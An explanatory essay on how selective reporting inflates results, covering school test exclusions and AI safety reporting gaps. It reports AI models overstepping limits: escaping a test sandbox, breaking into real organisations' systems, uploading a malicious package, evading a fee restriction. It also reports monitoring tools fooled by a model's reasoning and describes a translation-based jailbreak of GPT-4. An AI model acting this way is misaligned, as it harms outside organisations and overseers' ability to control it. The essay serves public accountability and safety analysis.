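If Waymo had begun with the most dangerous roads to avoid the criticism that it chose sunny cities and left the icy ones to human drivers, it would have risked lives to make its statistics more representative. Regulators generally want the opposite. Rules that the California DMV proposed in 2025 would require a manufacturer to complete 100,000 test miles in California within the conditions where it intends to operate, and to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The freeway ban follows the same logic, since it will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard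 to Public Safety’* (2026).

This practice, known as *staged release*, is not cream-skimming by the definition used here, because Waymo has no duty to drive in Minneapolis in January and it limits its main claim to the areas where it operates. It also advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

Staged release becomes misleading when someone presents a result from the easy setting as if it applied to all settings. The senators' letter gives a likely example. Tesla's chief financial officer reportedly claimed that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a person. The evidence behind the claim is limited to certain roads, weather and ages of the other car, but the claim omits these limits.

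Raw figures can also penalise a company for moving on to harder cases. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of FSD's miles on roads other than highways rose from 32 to 37 per cent. Its overall rate of major collisions fell by 20 per cent, but would have fallen by 29 per cent if the mix of roads in 2024 had been the same as in 2025. Both estimates of the fall are imprecise because the 2024 figures rest on only 106 collisions. A company judged on its overall rate therefore has a reason to keep its system on highways, even if the system is ready for other roads.

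### Systems that pass the hard cases to people

Other AI systems choose among cases one at a time. A customer-service assistant may answer routine questions and pass the rest to staff. Software that reads medical scans may clear those that look plainly normal and send the others to a radiologist.

Such a system usually gives each case a confidence score and handles only the cases that score above some threshold. Two quantities then describe its performance:

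share handled = cases above the threshold ÷ all cases

error rate = errors on handled cases ÷ cases handled

Raising the threshold lowers the share of cases handled. Plotting the error rate against that share at every threshold gives what is called a *risk–coverage curve*. ("Coverage" here means the share of cases handled, not the share behind a published result.) The right-hand end of the curve shows the system's error rate when it handles every case. The error rate falls as we move left if the confidence scores are any good, because the system first gives up the cases it is most likely to get wrong, but the curve is flat if the scores are useless.

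Suppose a company receives 1,000 enquiries, of which 600 are easy, 300 medium and 100 hard. Its system gets 1 per cent of the easy ones wrong, 10 per cent of the medium ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones. Its confidence scores sort the three kinds perfectly.

| What the system handles | Share handled | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 76 | 7.6% |
| Easy and medium | 90% | 36 | 4.0% |
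| Easy only | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |

The developer can cut the error rate from 7.6 to 1 per cent without improving the system, by having it handle a smaller share of cases. A buyer therefore learns very little from an error rate without also knowing what share of cases the system handled.

When an AI system takes the easy cases, the people who handle the rest will look worse. Suppose a company receives 600 easy enquiries, 300 medium ones and 100 hard ones, and its staff get 1 per cent of the easy ones wrong, 5 per cent of the medium ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones. The system has the same error rate as the staff on easy enquiries and twice their rate on the others. When the staff handle everything, they make 6 + 15 + 20 = 41 errors, a rate of 4.1 per cent. Once the system takes the easy enquiries, the staff make 35 errors in 400, or 8.75 per cent, although the company still makes 41 errors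 in total. A manager who compares the system's 1 per cent with the staff's 8.75 per cent may conclude that the system is almost nine times as accurate, and give it the medium enquiries too. The system would then make 36 errors and the staff 20, raising the total to 56.

The work also gets harder. If an easy enquiry takes a person 4 minutes, a medium one 10 and a hard one 30, the original 1,000 took 8,400 minutes, or 8.4 minutes each. The remaining 400 take 6,000 minutes, or 15 minutes each. The system has removed 60 per cent of the enquiries but only 29 per cent of the work. A company that cuts its staff by 60 per cent will have 3,360 minutes of staff time for 6,000 minutes of work, and the remaining staff will probably start making more mistakes.

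Handing over hard cases can still be a good idea. In the example, people should plainly take the enquiries on which the system errs twice as often. If the company keeps all its staff, they can spend 21 minutes on each remaining enquiry instead of the 15 it needs, and may do better than before. As with the district hospital's burns patients, the arrangement is honest if somebody has accepted responsibility for the hard cases and has the means to handle them. A developer misleads if it advertises the 1 per cent error rate as the system's rate on enquiries in general, or compares it with the error rate of staff who have only the hard ones.

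For medical scans, even the error rate on handled cases can be falsely reassuring, because most scans are normal. Suppose 6 of 1,000 scans show cancer, and the software clears 600 scans, including one with cancer. Its error rate on the scans it handled is 0.17 per cent, but it has missed one cancer in six. A hospital would need both figures, and also the number of cancers radiologists miss in the scans passed to them.

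### Languages and users who bring in little money

Testing an AI model in another language requires fluent speakers who know which answers would be harmful in that language. Much of the cost is the same however many people use the language. A $50,000 set of tests costs a tenth of a cent per user for a language with 50 million users, but 50 cents per user for one with 100,000. A developer that cares about revenue will therefore test the languages with the most users first. The same applies to any small group with unusual needs, such as people who use a model through a screen reader.

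A taxi company can keep its cars out of a city, but a general-purpose chatbot will often answer in languages its developer never meant to support. People who use it in those languages are like pupils whom a school has admitted but never tested, and any claim about general use covers them too.

The gap in safety between languages can be large. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used machine translation to put harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English, but to 79 per cent when the user could try several of the less-used languages. These results show that safety training in English need not carry over to other languages, though GPT-4 is now several generations old, so they don't show how large the gap is in current models.

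An overall average can hide such a gap even if the developer has tested every language. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests in English and 80 per cent in each of 19 other languages, and 95 per cent of its traffic is in English. Weighted by traffic, its refusal rate is 98 per cent, which describes the typical request. If each language counts equally, the rate is 81 per cent, which is closer to what a speaker of a randomly chosen language would get. If a safety report gives one refusal rate without naming the languages behind it, readers cannot tell which of these figures it resembles, or whether the testers used only English.

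For deliberate misuse, both averages are too optimistic. Someone who wants help with a weapon can translate the request into whichever language the model handles worst and translate the answer back, so the model's weakest language matters even to people who don't speak it.

Launching in a few languages first is still reasonable, for the same reason that Waymo started in a few cities. A developer with good tests in English and none in Zulu would not help Zulu speakers by promising them a safe product. But blocking every untested language may leave people who speak only those languages with a worse tool or none. A developer that lets the model answer anyway can at least name the languages it tested and give a separate result for each. If it has tested only in English and calls the model safe for general use, it is applying its English results to every language, much as a carmaker might quote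 its highway record for every road.

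## How schools have changed who sits the test

A school can admit every applicant, keep them all, and still publish a score that leaves out its weakest pupils. This kind of selection is the closest to safety reporting, where the models people use may not be the ones that were tested. It is also easier to study than selection at admission, because governments usually know both who is enrolled and who took the test.

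The effect on a school's average is simple to work out:

inflation = share of pupils missing × (average of those tested − average of those missing)

If a tenth of the pupils are missing and would have scored 30 points below the rest, the published average is 3 points too high, but it is about right if the missing pupils are typical. The distortion depends on how the missing pupils would have scored as well as how many there are, so it can't be estimated from a count alone.

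Weak pupils miss tests for many reasons unrelated to a school's reputation, including being absent more often in general. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns that these reasons would not produce, such as a jump in missed tests when scores begin to have consequences, or a change that lasts only as long as the test.

### Disability labels

Florida began testing pupils to judge their schools in 1996–97. Pupils with a speech or language impairment, and those taught in hospital or at home, had to take the tests. The scores of pupils with any other recognised disability did not count towards the school's results, so a school could raise its average by moving a weak pupil into an exempt category.

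Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, followed every pupil from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large counties. The share of pupils with a disability that would exempt them from the tests was 7.3 per cent in 1991–92, 8.8 per cent in the year before the tests began and 10.8 per cent three years later. Because the share was already growing before the tests, the later rise alone proves little about their effect.

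The grade at which pupils got the label is better evidence. Fourth grade was the first in which scores had consequences for the school. Before the tests began, 3.3 per cent of low-income third graders without an exempt label had received one by the following year. Afterwards, 3.8 per cent had. The figure for better-off pupils was 1.9 per cent in both periods. Neither group's rate changed significantly between any other grades in elementary school, whereas a general trend towards diagnosing more disabilities would probably have affected those grades too.

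Money is another possible explanation, since schools often get extra funds for disabled pupils. Figlio and Getzler cite research that attributes nearly 40 per cent of the growth in Texas's disability rates to financial incentives, but Florida made no major change to this funding during the study period. Schools might also have become better at spotting disabilities. But in the two counties with suitable test records, low scorers who already had a disability label became more likely to move from a category that counted to one that didn't. Some of those new diagnoses may have been correct, but better detection does not explain why they became more common when the tests arrived.

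The approaching test may have made teachers look more closely at struggling third graders, some of whom needed the help. Those pupils would be better off, but the school's average would be just as inflated.

The size of the effect is much less certain than the pattern. In Figlio and Getzler's simplest model, the tests raised a pupil's chance of having an exempt label by 5.6 percentage points, although the share of pupils with one rose by only 2 points between 1995–96 and 1998–99. With separate trends for richer and poorer pupils, the estimate for poorer pupils was 4.8 points across the six counties, but 2.8 in the two with test records. At entry to fourth grade, where the evidence is clearest, the change was five extra low-income pupils in every thousand.

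Texas rated schools partly by their pass rates, which offered a different way to detect the same behaviour. Schools got a better rating at each fixed cut-off, so an exemption helped most at a school just short of the next one. Suppose the cut-off is 80 per cent. A school where 78 pupils in 100 pass can reach it by exempting three who would fail, since 78/97 is 80.4 per cent. A school where 60 pass would have to exempt 25, and one where 85 pass has nothing to gain.

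In *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, Cullen and Reback used these jumps in the reward to test whether schools were choosing who counted, and concluded that they were, to a moderate degree. Changes in how doctors or teachers recognise disability cannot easily explain this, because such changes would not be expected to follow the cut-offs. But Cullen and Reback could not tell from aggregate data whether a particular child's exemption was justified. Figlio and Getzler also cite a study of Chicago by Jacob, who found that low achievers in struggling schools were the most likely to enter special education. The three studies used different methods in different states, so a flaw in one of them is less likely to explain the result.

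In Chile, exemptions from the test fell in every grade after officials began to check them. Bennett, Neilson and Rojas Souyet (2026), in *Beyond Exclusion*, report that in 2011 the authorities found about half of the exemption certificates did not comply with the rules. From 2012, a registered health professional had to issue each certificate, and officials checked the reasons. A drop in improper exemptions may not explain the whole decline, because the new rules also limited the permitted reasons to permanent special needs, so some children with real but temporary difficulties no longer qualified.

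Schools still have an incentive to relabel children when disabled pupils' scores count. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law signed in 2002, required schools to test disabled pupils and meet a target for them as a separate group. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would want to classify stronger pupils, such as high achievers with mild dyslexia, as disabled to help the group reach its target.

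### Suspensions during the tests

A suspended pupil is still enrolled but may not be in school on the day of the test. Figlio studied this in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, using 41,803 incidents at 504 Florida schools over four years. According to Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006), two pupils were suspended for each incident, and one got a longer punishment than the other in 60 per cent of cases.

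Figlio compared two pupils involved in the same incident, which largely controlled for differences in what had happened. Low scorers received harsher punishments than high scorers all year, which could reflect worse disciplinary records or a larger part in the trouble. But the gap grew substantially during the testing period, and only in the grades that took the tests. A pupil's past record can't explain a gap that widens for a few weeks and then narrows again. Weak pupils may also behave worse than their classmates under the stress of a test, which is harder to rule out because it would also happen only in tested grades and at that time of year.

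An earlier version of the study, which Figlio and Getzler cite, found that low scorers got fewer and shorter suspensions in the "cram period" before the tests, apparently because schools wanted them in class while there was still time to teach them. This finding also links punishment to the test calendar, but it is not evidence of selection, because the schools were keeping weak pupils in class.

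Florida's education department replied that keeping low scorers away would no longer help a school, because since 2002 the state had based rewards on improvement instead of overall performance. This later change in incentives does not explain the pattern Figlio found. The reply is also only partly right, because a school judged on improvement has less reason to remove a weak pupil who is making progress, but it still gains if pupils who are not improving stay at home.

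### Absence on the day

Chile publishes each school's average score on a national test, which parents can use to choose among voucher schools. The scores also affect teachers' bonuses. Every year the press reported that some schools discouraged weak pupils from attending on test days, but nobody had checked how common this was.

Cuesta, González and Larroulet Philippi (2020), in *Distorted quality signals in school markets*, compared the attendance of fourth graders, who took the test in October 2013, with that of third graders in the same schools, who didn't. They took the gap between the two grades on the test days and subtracted the gap on ordinary days around them. This cancels out anything that keeps children of both ages at home, such as bad weather.

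In Chile, fourth graders' attendance rose by about 2 percentage points on test days. It rose by 3 points among pupils with high marks in class but fell by 2 points among those with low marks. This difference isn't visible in the overall figure, and Bennett and colleagues note that the country's testing agency had generally reported that attendance on test days was as high as usual or higher.

Cuesta and colleagues then estimated what the absent pupils would have scored:

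1. For each school, they used the pupils who took the test to work out how scores depended on class marks, and on whether a pupil was repeating the year or had just changed schools.
2. They applied the result to the absent pupils and predicted a score for each.
3. They repeated the prediction a hundred times, varying the estimated relationship to allow for its uncertainty.
4. They recalculated the school's average with the predicted scores included, and subtracted it from the published average. They called the difference the distortion.

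From 2005 to 2013 the average distortion was 2.7 points, or 0.10 standard deviations of school averages. It was above zero in 80 per cent of cases and significantly above zero in about 31 per cent.

Part of that distortion would exist even if no school or pupil reacted to the test. In the records Bennett and colleagues used, the tenth of fourth graders with the lowest marks attended on 86 per cent of the days before a test, compared with 95 per cent for the top tenth. More weak pupils than strong ones would therefore miss even an unannounced test, so the published average would still be too high.

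The harm arises because some schools' averages were inflated much more than others. If every average were 2.7 points too high, parents could still rank the schools correctly. Cuesta and colleagues estimated how families trade off scores, fees and distance, and calculated that about 3 per cent of pupils would go to a different school if parents saw corrected scores. Those pupils would move to schools whose true averages were 17 to 19 points higher. These estimates assume that the better schools had room and admitted anyone who applied. The errors in public programmes do not depend on that assumption. The government paid 13 per cent of the teacher bonuses to the wrong schools, and it put 4 per cent of schools in the wrong category of a red, yellow and green guide sent to parents.

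Cuesta and colleagues did not fully establish the cause. Distortions were larger in for-profit schools and where schools competed harder for pupils, which would fit with schools managing attendance. But bonuses for teachers made no clear difference, and keen pupils may choose on their own to make sure they attend on test days.

### Did the stakes or the test keep pupils away?

Bennett and colleagues examined the same question using daily attendance records for five tested grades from 2011 and from 2013 to 2017. Absences of weak pupils were a problem mainly among young children. In second grade in 2015, testing lowered attendance by 8 percentage points among the tenth of pupils with the lowest marks and raised it by 3 points among the top tenth. In fourth grade, attendance among the lowest tenth fell by 2 or 3 points between 2013 and 2015. From sixth grade on, this drop had mostly disappeared,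 though strong pupils still tended to attend more on test days.

Dread of tests does not seem to explain why weak pupils miss Chile's test. Chile tries out new questions on a sample of schools, using nearly the same procedures as the real test, but nobody calculates or publishes the results. If dread kept weak pupils at home, they would have missed these trials too, but Bennett and colleagues found almost no change in who attended. Only one of the five trials they studied was in second grade, where absence from the real test was worst. In that trial, attendance among the lowest tenth fell by an estimated 1 point, with a standard error of 1 point, so a fall of 6 to 8 points, as on the real test, is very unlikely. Bennett and colleagues also repeated the main analysis without the pupils who had disability exemptions and got nearly the same result.

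The consequences attached to the test seem to matter, but that does not show what schools did. In a 2017 survey of pupils who took the test, fourth graders with the lowest marks were 12 percentage points less likely than those with the highest to say that teachers had told them about it. The lowest scorers were 34 points more likely to remember a promise of good grades if the school did well. Bennett and colleagues suggest that such promises could discourage weak pupils from attending. A child might worry, for instance, about spoiling the result for everyone else. This is speculative, and the survey did not include the children who stayed away. Strong pupils may also remember announcements better.

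Bennett and colleagues also tried to identify which schools were responsible. Using data on fourth grade in the Santiago region in 2017, they predicted what each school's attendance would have been if the test day were an ordinary one, then sorted the schools by how far actual attendance differed from the prediction. In 157 of the 734 schools, attendance among pupils with the lowest marks was 17 percentage points below the prediction. In the other 577, it was about as predicted or slightly higher. Of the 157 schools, 17 per cent were in the official category that can lead to closure, compared with 6 per cent of the rest.

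Bennett and colleagues call these schools "strategic", which goes further than the evidence. The method sorts schools by attendance, so it can't distinguish a head teacher who told weak pupils to stay at home from one who did nothing when they stayed away. The link with the threat of closure does make a motive more plausible.

They also found that predicting missing scores is less reliable for a single school than for the whole country. They removed a random tenth of the actual scores and predicted them. The predictions were right on average, but in a quarter of schools they were off by at least half a standard deviation, or about 25 points. With a tenth of the pupils missing, an error of that size moves a school's average by about 2.5 points, nearly as much as the average distortion that Cuesta and colleagues were trying to correct.

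### Gone before the exam

A school can also keep pupils out of the results by preventing them from reaching the tested year. In *Accountability Texas-style*, Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008) studied Texas, which tested high school pupils in tenth grade. They found that sharp increases in the number of ninth graders who repeated the year or disappeared from school were associated with higher tenth-grade scores. Schools would produce this pattern by holding weak pupils back or letting them go, but the association cannot rule out that they became stricter about promotion and improved their teaching at the same time.

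Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond also found that elementary schools disproportionately excluded low achievers from the state test, and that gains on the state test did not appear on another test with no consequences for schools. The missing gains do not by themselves show selection, because teaching to the test would produce the same difference even if every pupil took both tests. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* notes that scores on high-stakes tests often rise sharply while scores on low-stakes tests of similar content barely move.

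In England, *off-rolling* means removing a pupil from a school's roll for the school's benefit rather than the pupil's. Pupils take their final compulsory exams, GCSEs, at the end of year 11, when they are about 16. A school's published results cover the pupils on its roll in January of year 11, so a pupil who leaves in the autumn before does not count towards them. Off-rolling is a form of push-out, like the departures from voucher schools, but the concern here is when pupils leave.

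Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, compared school rolls for January 2017 and January 2018. In *Off-rolling* (2019), it reported more than 20,000 pupil movements between years 10 and 11, with no known destination for about half. Using a statistical model, it identified around 340 schools with exceptional levels of movement two years running, up from around 300 the year before. Ofsted warned that the movements may have legitimate reasons and that the increase does not necessarily mean more off-rolling.

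Emigration is one important reason pupils leave school rolls. Schools Week's *Almost 8000 pupils disappeared from schools last year* reports that researchers at FFT Education Datalab, who analyse English school records, used migration and death statistics to estimate that 50 to 60 per cent of the pupils they were trying to trace had left England or died. The remaining 6,200 to 7,700 were apparently still in the country but had no results, or none that counted for any recognised school. Other pupils leave to be educated at home. FFT Education Datalab's *Who's left 2019, part two* (2019) points out that parents are entitled to choose home education, and that the concern is about those who would have preferred their child to stay in school.

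The Education Policy Institute's *Unexplained pupil exits* used more than a decade of government data to narrow the estimate by excluding departures that looked like family decisions. The researchers still counted 55,300 exits by 49,100 pupils, according to The Independent's *Nearly 50,000 children disappear from schools without explanation, study finds*. Six per cent of secondary schools (330) accounted for 23 per cent of the exits, or about 39 each, compared with about 8 at each of the other schools. Differences in size and intake could explain some of this concentration, since a third of children in care had an unexplained move, compared with one in seven disadvantaged pupils.

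The institute later estimated that more than 60,000 year 11 pupils had left a secondary school without explanation over the previous five years, Tes reported. The institute said it could not conclusively call these exits off-rolling because the figures did not show whether leaving was in the pupil's interest. The totals also do not include a comparison with pupils whose results would not have counted.

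More recent figures cover a broader group. Whittaker reports in *Far more children 'missing' from school than DfE estimates, says EPI* that almost one in ten pupils leave the English education system by year 11. Ofsted's annual report of December 2025, covered by Tes, found 19 per cent more children missing education entirely than a year earlier. Neither figure separates children whom a school removed from those whose families emigrated, chose home education or lost contact with schools for other reasons.

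The best evidence about a particular school comes from visiting it. Allen-Kinross's *Ormiston school rapped for off-rolling pupils to PRU* describes an inspection of Ormiston Denes Academy in Suffolk. Inspectors found that off-rolling was "well established" there and that people described it as "local practice". Ofsted praised the school for better teaching and rising standards, but still rated it inadequate. A statistical model can help inspectors decide which schools to visit, but it could not have shown how people at the school described off-rolling.

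### Teaching the pupils near the pass mark

Schools can also raise their pass rate by concentrating on pupils who are just below the pass mark. If the pass mark is 60 and extra lessons add 5 points, a school gains a pass by giving them to a pupil on 57, but none by giving them to a pupil on 30 or 80. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found signs of this in Chicago. After the city and then the federal government began to hold schools accountable for test results, pupils in the middle of the range improved in reading and maths, while the weakest did not.

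The weakest pupils lose out whether a school concentrates its teaching on the middle or exempts weak pupils from the test, but only exemptions change who is tested. When a school concentrates on the middle, weak pupils still sit the test and their low scores still count. The extra passes come from children who scored higher, whereas a school that exempts three weak pupils can raise its pass rate without anybody learning more.

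Detecting the two practices also takes different data. Neal and Schanzenbach could see who had gained and who hadn't from scores across the whole range. Pupils who never took the test have no scores, so finding them requires a list of everyone who should have taken it.

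## Which AI models and records are left out of safety testing

English school inspectors can check exam results against the January roll of pupils, but nobody keeps a similar list of AI models. Outsiders can identify the models a company has released, but they depend on the company to say whether it left out models that only its staff use, or records of what its models did during tests.

A company may leave a gap in a safety report because it expects a bad result, or because filling the gap would take time or money. It may also be unaware of the gap. An accidental gap is not cream-skimming, because nobody decided which cases to include.

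### Releases without a published result

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, the firm could match published safety results to 31 specific models (3.6 per cent). For nine models (1.1 per cent), the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information but no model-specific result.

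The total almost certainly includes many minor variants, since it averages about 95 models per company in under six years. Suppose a company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes tests of only the largest, which nine in ten users choose. Its coverage is 10 per cent if we count releases but 90 per cent if we count users. The total also goes back to 2021, so a recent improvement may not show in it.

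Companies considered 31 models worth reporting on, but published the results for 22 of them only after launch. This delay is harder to explain by saying that the models were minor variants.

The companies may have tested many of the 813 models privately. China also has official testing. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (ChinAI, 2026) describes a programme in which companies register their models for assessment, and the organisers then issue certificates and publicise results. But a company that can decide which models to register could put forward only its safest ones.

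The formula for missing pupils also shows how wrong a reader could be in assuming that the 31 models are typical. Suppose they refuse 95 per cent of dangerous requests on average, and the other 826 would refuse 85 per cent. The reader's estimate for all 857 is then too high by 0.964 × 10 = 9.6 points, nearly the whole difference between the two groups. If the other models would refuse just as often, the estimate is right. We cannot tell from the count alone which is true, or whether any company left out a model because of its results.

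The SemiAnalysis count also cannot show whether Chinese companies disclose less than American ones, because it covered only Chinese releases. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers American developers but compares companies instead of counting releases. It records which dangerous skills each company tested for and whether the final tests used the released version. A company could do well in such a comparison by reporting fully on its best-known model while publishing nothing about a dozen others.

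Practice also varies within each country. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that xAI, an American company, and Z.ai, one of the nine in the SemiAnalysis count, had begun to share more about how they assess risks, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. The index's reviewers also praised Chinese companies for safety practices that domestic regulation requires, such as reporting incidents. A count of published test results would miss these practices.

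### Late reports and exempt categories

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) point out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It had made similar promises to the G7 and at a summit in Seoul. Google described the new model as its most capable yet, so the White House promise almost certainly applied.

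A Google spokesperson replied on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report had not appeared a week later, but Google published it that spring, and it was among the three that Reed and colleagues examined.

If its reply was accurate, Google had safety results at launch but published only the capability scores, announcing that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It may have published the scores first simply because a safety report takes longer to write. Outsiders could tell that the model card was missing, because both the promise and the launch were public, but they could not tell why.

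OpenAI also published the system card for Deep Research, its research assistant, weeks after releasing the product. Such delays matter more when companies replace their models quickly. If a model is current for six months and its report arrives four weeks late, people use it without the report for about 15 per cent of that time.

A company can also avoid a report if its promise doesn't cover the release. The White House promise covered only major public releases that were more powerful than anything before them. A developer could therefore call a new model experimental, or say it is not a *frontier* model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. The EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a secondary compilation, lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as having no technical safety report. If GPT-4.1 was no more powerful than the models already available, the White House promise did not require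 one.

These labels resemble the disability categories in Florida, where schools helped classify pupils and the classification determined whether a pupil's score counted. A label may be correct, as some of those diagnoses were. A trial with a few hundred users is a sensible way to find faults, and a full report on every small update would take testers' time away from riskier models. But calling a model experimental does not protect its users, so a company that offers an "experimental" model to millions of people has the same reason to publish safety results as it would for any other launch.

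Outsiders could look for a pattern like the one that exposed Florida's schools by checking whether a company uses the label mainly for small trials or also for widely used models whose reports are not ready. The few cases from 2025 are not enough to tell.

Some of these voluntary promises have since been backed by law. But as Chae and colleagues noted, the European and Californian disclosure laws apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so what a developer must disclose still depends on whether a model meets a threshold. A computing threshold is harder for developers to manipulate than the label "experimental".

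### Models that only the company uses

Promises about public releases do not cover models that a company never releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is unusual in discussing two such models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), describes Model 1 as broadly similar to Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, and Model 2 as somewhat better. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

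The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and had not put it through the full set of pre-release tests. There is a reasonable case for this, since the public can't misuse a model they can't reach, and testing how a model treats a distressed teenager is of little use if only engineers talk to it.

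But a company's internal use of a model carries risks too. Claude models write a large majority of the code in Anthropic's production software, so a model that wrote subtly harmful code could do damage even if it had no customers. An internal model can also affect outsiders directly. In one of the security incidents described below, an unreleased Anthropic research model broke into a real company's systems during a test.

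The words "before deployment" can be misleading, because they may mean only before release to customers. In its entry on OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside testers finished their work only after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly to its own staff.

Anthropic presumably chose not to run every test on Model 2, and the lack of public users is a plausible reason. Outsiders know about the gap only because Anthropic disclosed it, and a developer that never mentions its internal models will appear to have no gap. SemiAnalysis could list the models that Chinese companies had released, but outsiders cannot list a company's internal models, so they cannot calculate what share of them the company has tested.

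### How many incidents there were depends on the search

Safety reports also draw on records of what models did. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into the systems of real organisations during a test. The model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic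 had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

In September Anthropic reported that its first search had been incomplete. To disclose the incidents quickly, it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The earliest of the first three was from April. Anthropic then searched far more widely.

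| What Anthropic searched | Running total of incidents |
|---|---|
| 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | 3 |
| The set of transcripts that the first search missed | 4 |
| About 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity | 4 |

The widest search began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which picked out 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

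The number of transcripts is a poor basis for an incident rate. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in about 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in about 120 million. The second rate looks more than 2,500 times better, although Anthropic had found an extra incident. About 98 per cent of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access in the first scan, and a model that can't reach the internet has no opportunity to attack anyone there. Including those transcripts lowers the rate without providing evidence that the model is safer.

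A useful rate would be the number of incidents divided by the number of runs that were actually connected to the internet, which the July report does not give. Even the 141,006 runs are not quite the right eligible set, because Anthropic said only that Claude could have obtained internet access in them, though thezvi writes as if it had open access in all of them.

The wide search found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring. But a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and the wide search might do worse with incidents unlike the known ones. The reviewing model can also be misled. In separate tests of its monitoring tools, Anthropic found that some would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because Mythos 5's written reasoning led them to treat the incident as a simulation.

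The total also depends on what counts as an incident. The four exclude one that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model had internet access by design in those tests. The four also exclude milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Counting test runs instead of incidents raises the total to seven, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four separate runs.

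Anthropic also changed its classification after reading the transcripts more closely. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had ignored evidence that the targets were real and had behaved recklessly. A count of alignment failures would have included few or none of these incidents in July, and at least three in September.

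The missed transcripts look like an accident made more likely by haste. Anthropic had already disclosed three embarrassing incidents, and it published the fourth with an account of why it had missed it, which a company hiding bad cases wouldn't normally do. Less reassuringly, thezvi points out that Anthropic noticed none of the incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

An outsider would have had little chance of finding the fourth incident or checking that there was no fifth. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had not released the logs he had asked for or answered his question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers over the past year.

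Anthropic deserves credit for searching and for publishing what it found, but ranking developers by incident count would penalize it for doing so. Suppose two developers have ten incidents each, and one searches 90% of its records while the other searches 10%. If the incidents are spread evenly through the records, the first will report nine, the second will report one, and a developer that doesn't search will report none.

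### Conversations that bypassed the filters

Anthropic's August report also disclosed a gap in its safeguards. The company uses *classifiers*, programs that check conversations and block those that could help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where paid contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to models through these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to figures from the report cited by The Next Web.

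The cause was a software setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations. Nobody would have seen a warning, and dangerous conversations could be found later only by going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated would-be attackers.

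The gap still existed in February 2026, when Anthropic published an earlier report on whether its AI systems posed a catastrophic risk. Conversations with contractors were eligible for that assessment because they involved the same systems. Anthropic now says that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

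To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate *red-teaming*, in which testers try to get harmful answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
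| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read from the last two groups, although a few could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

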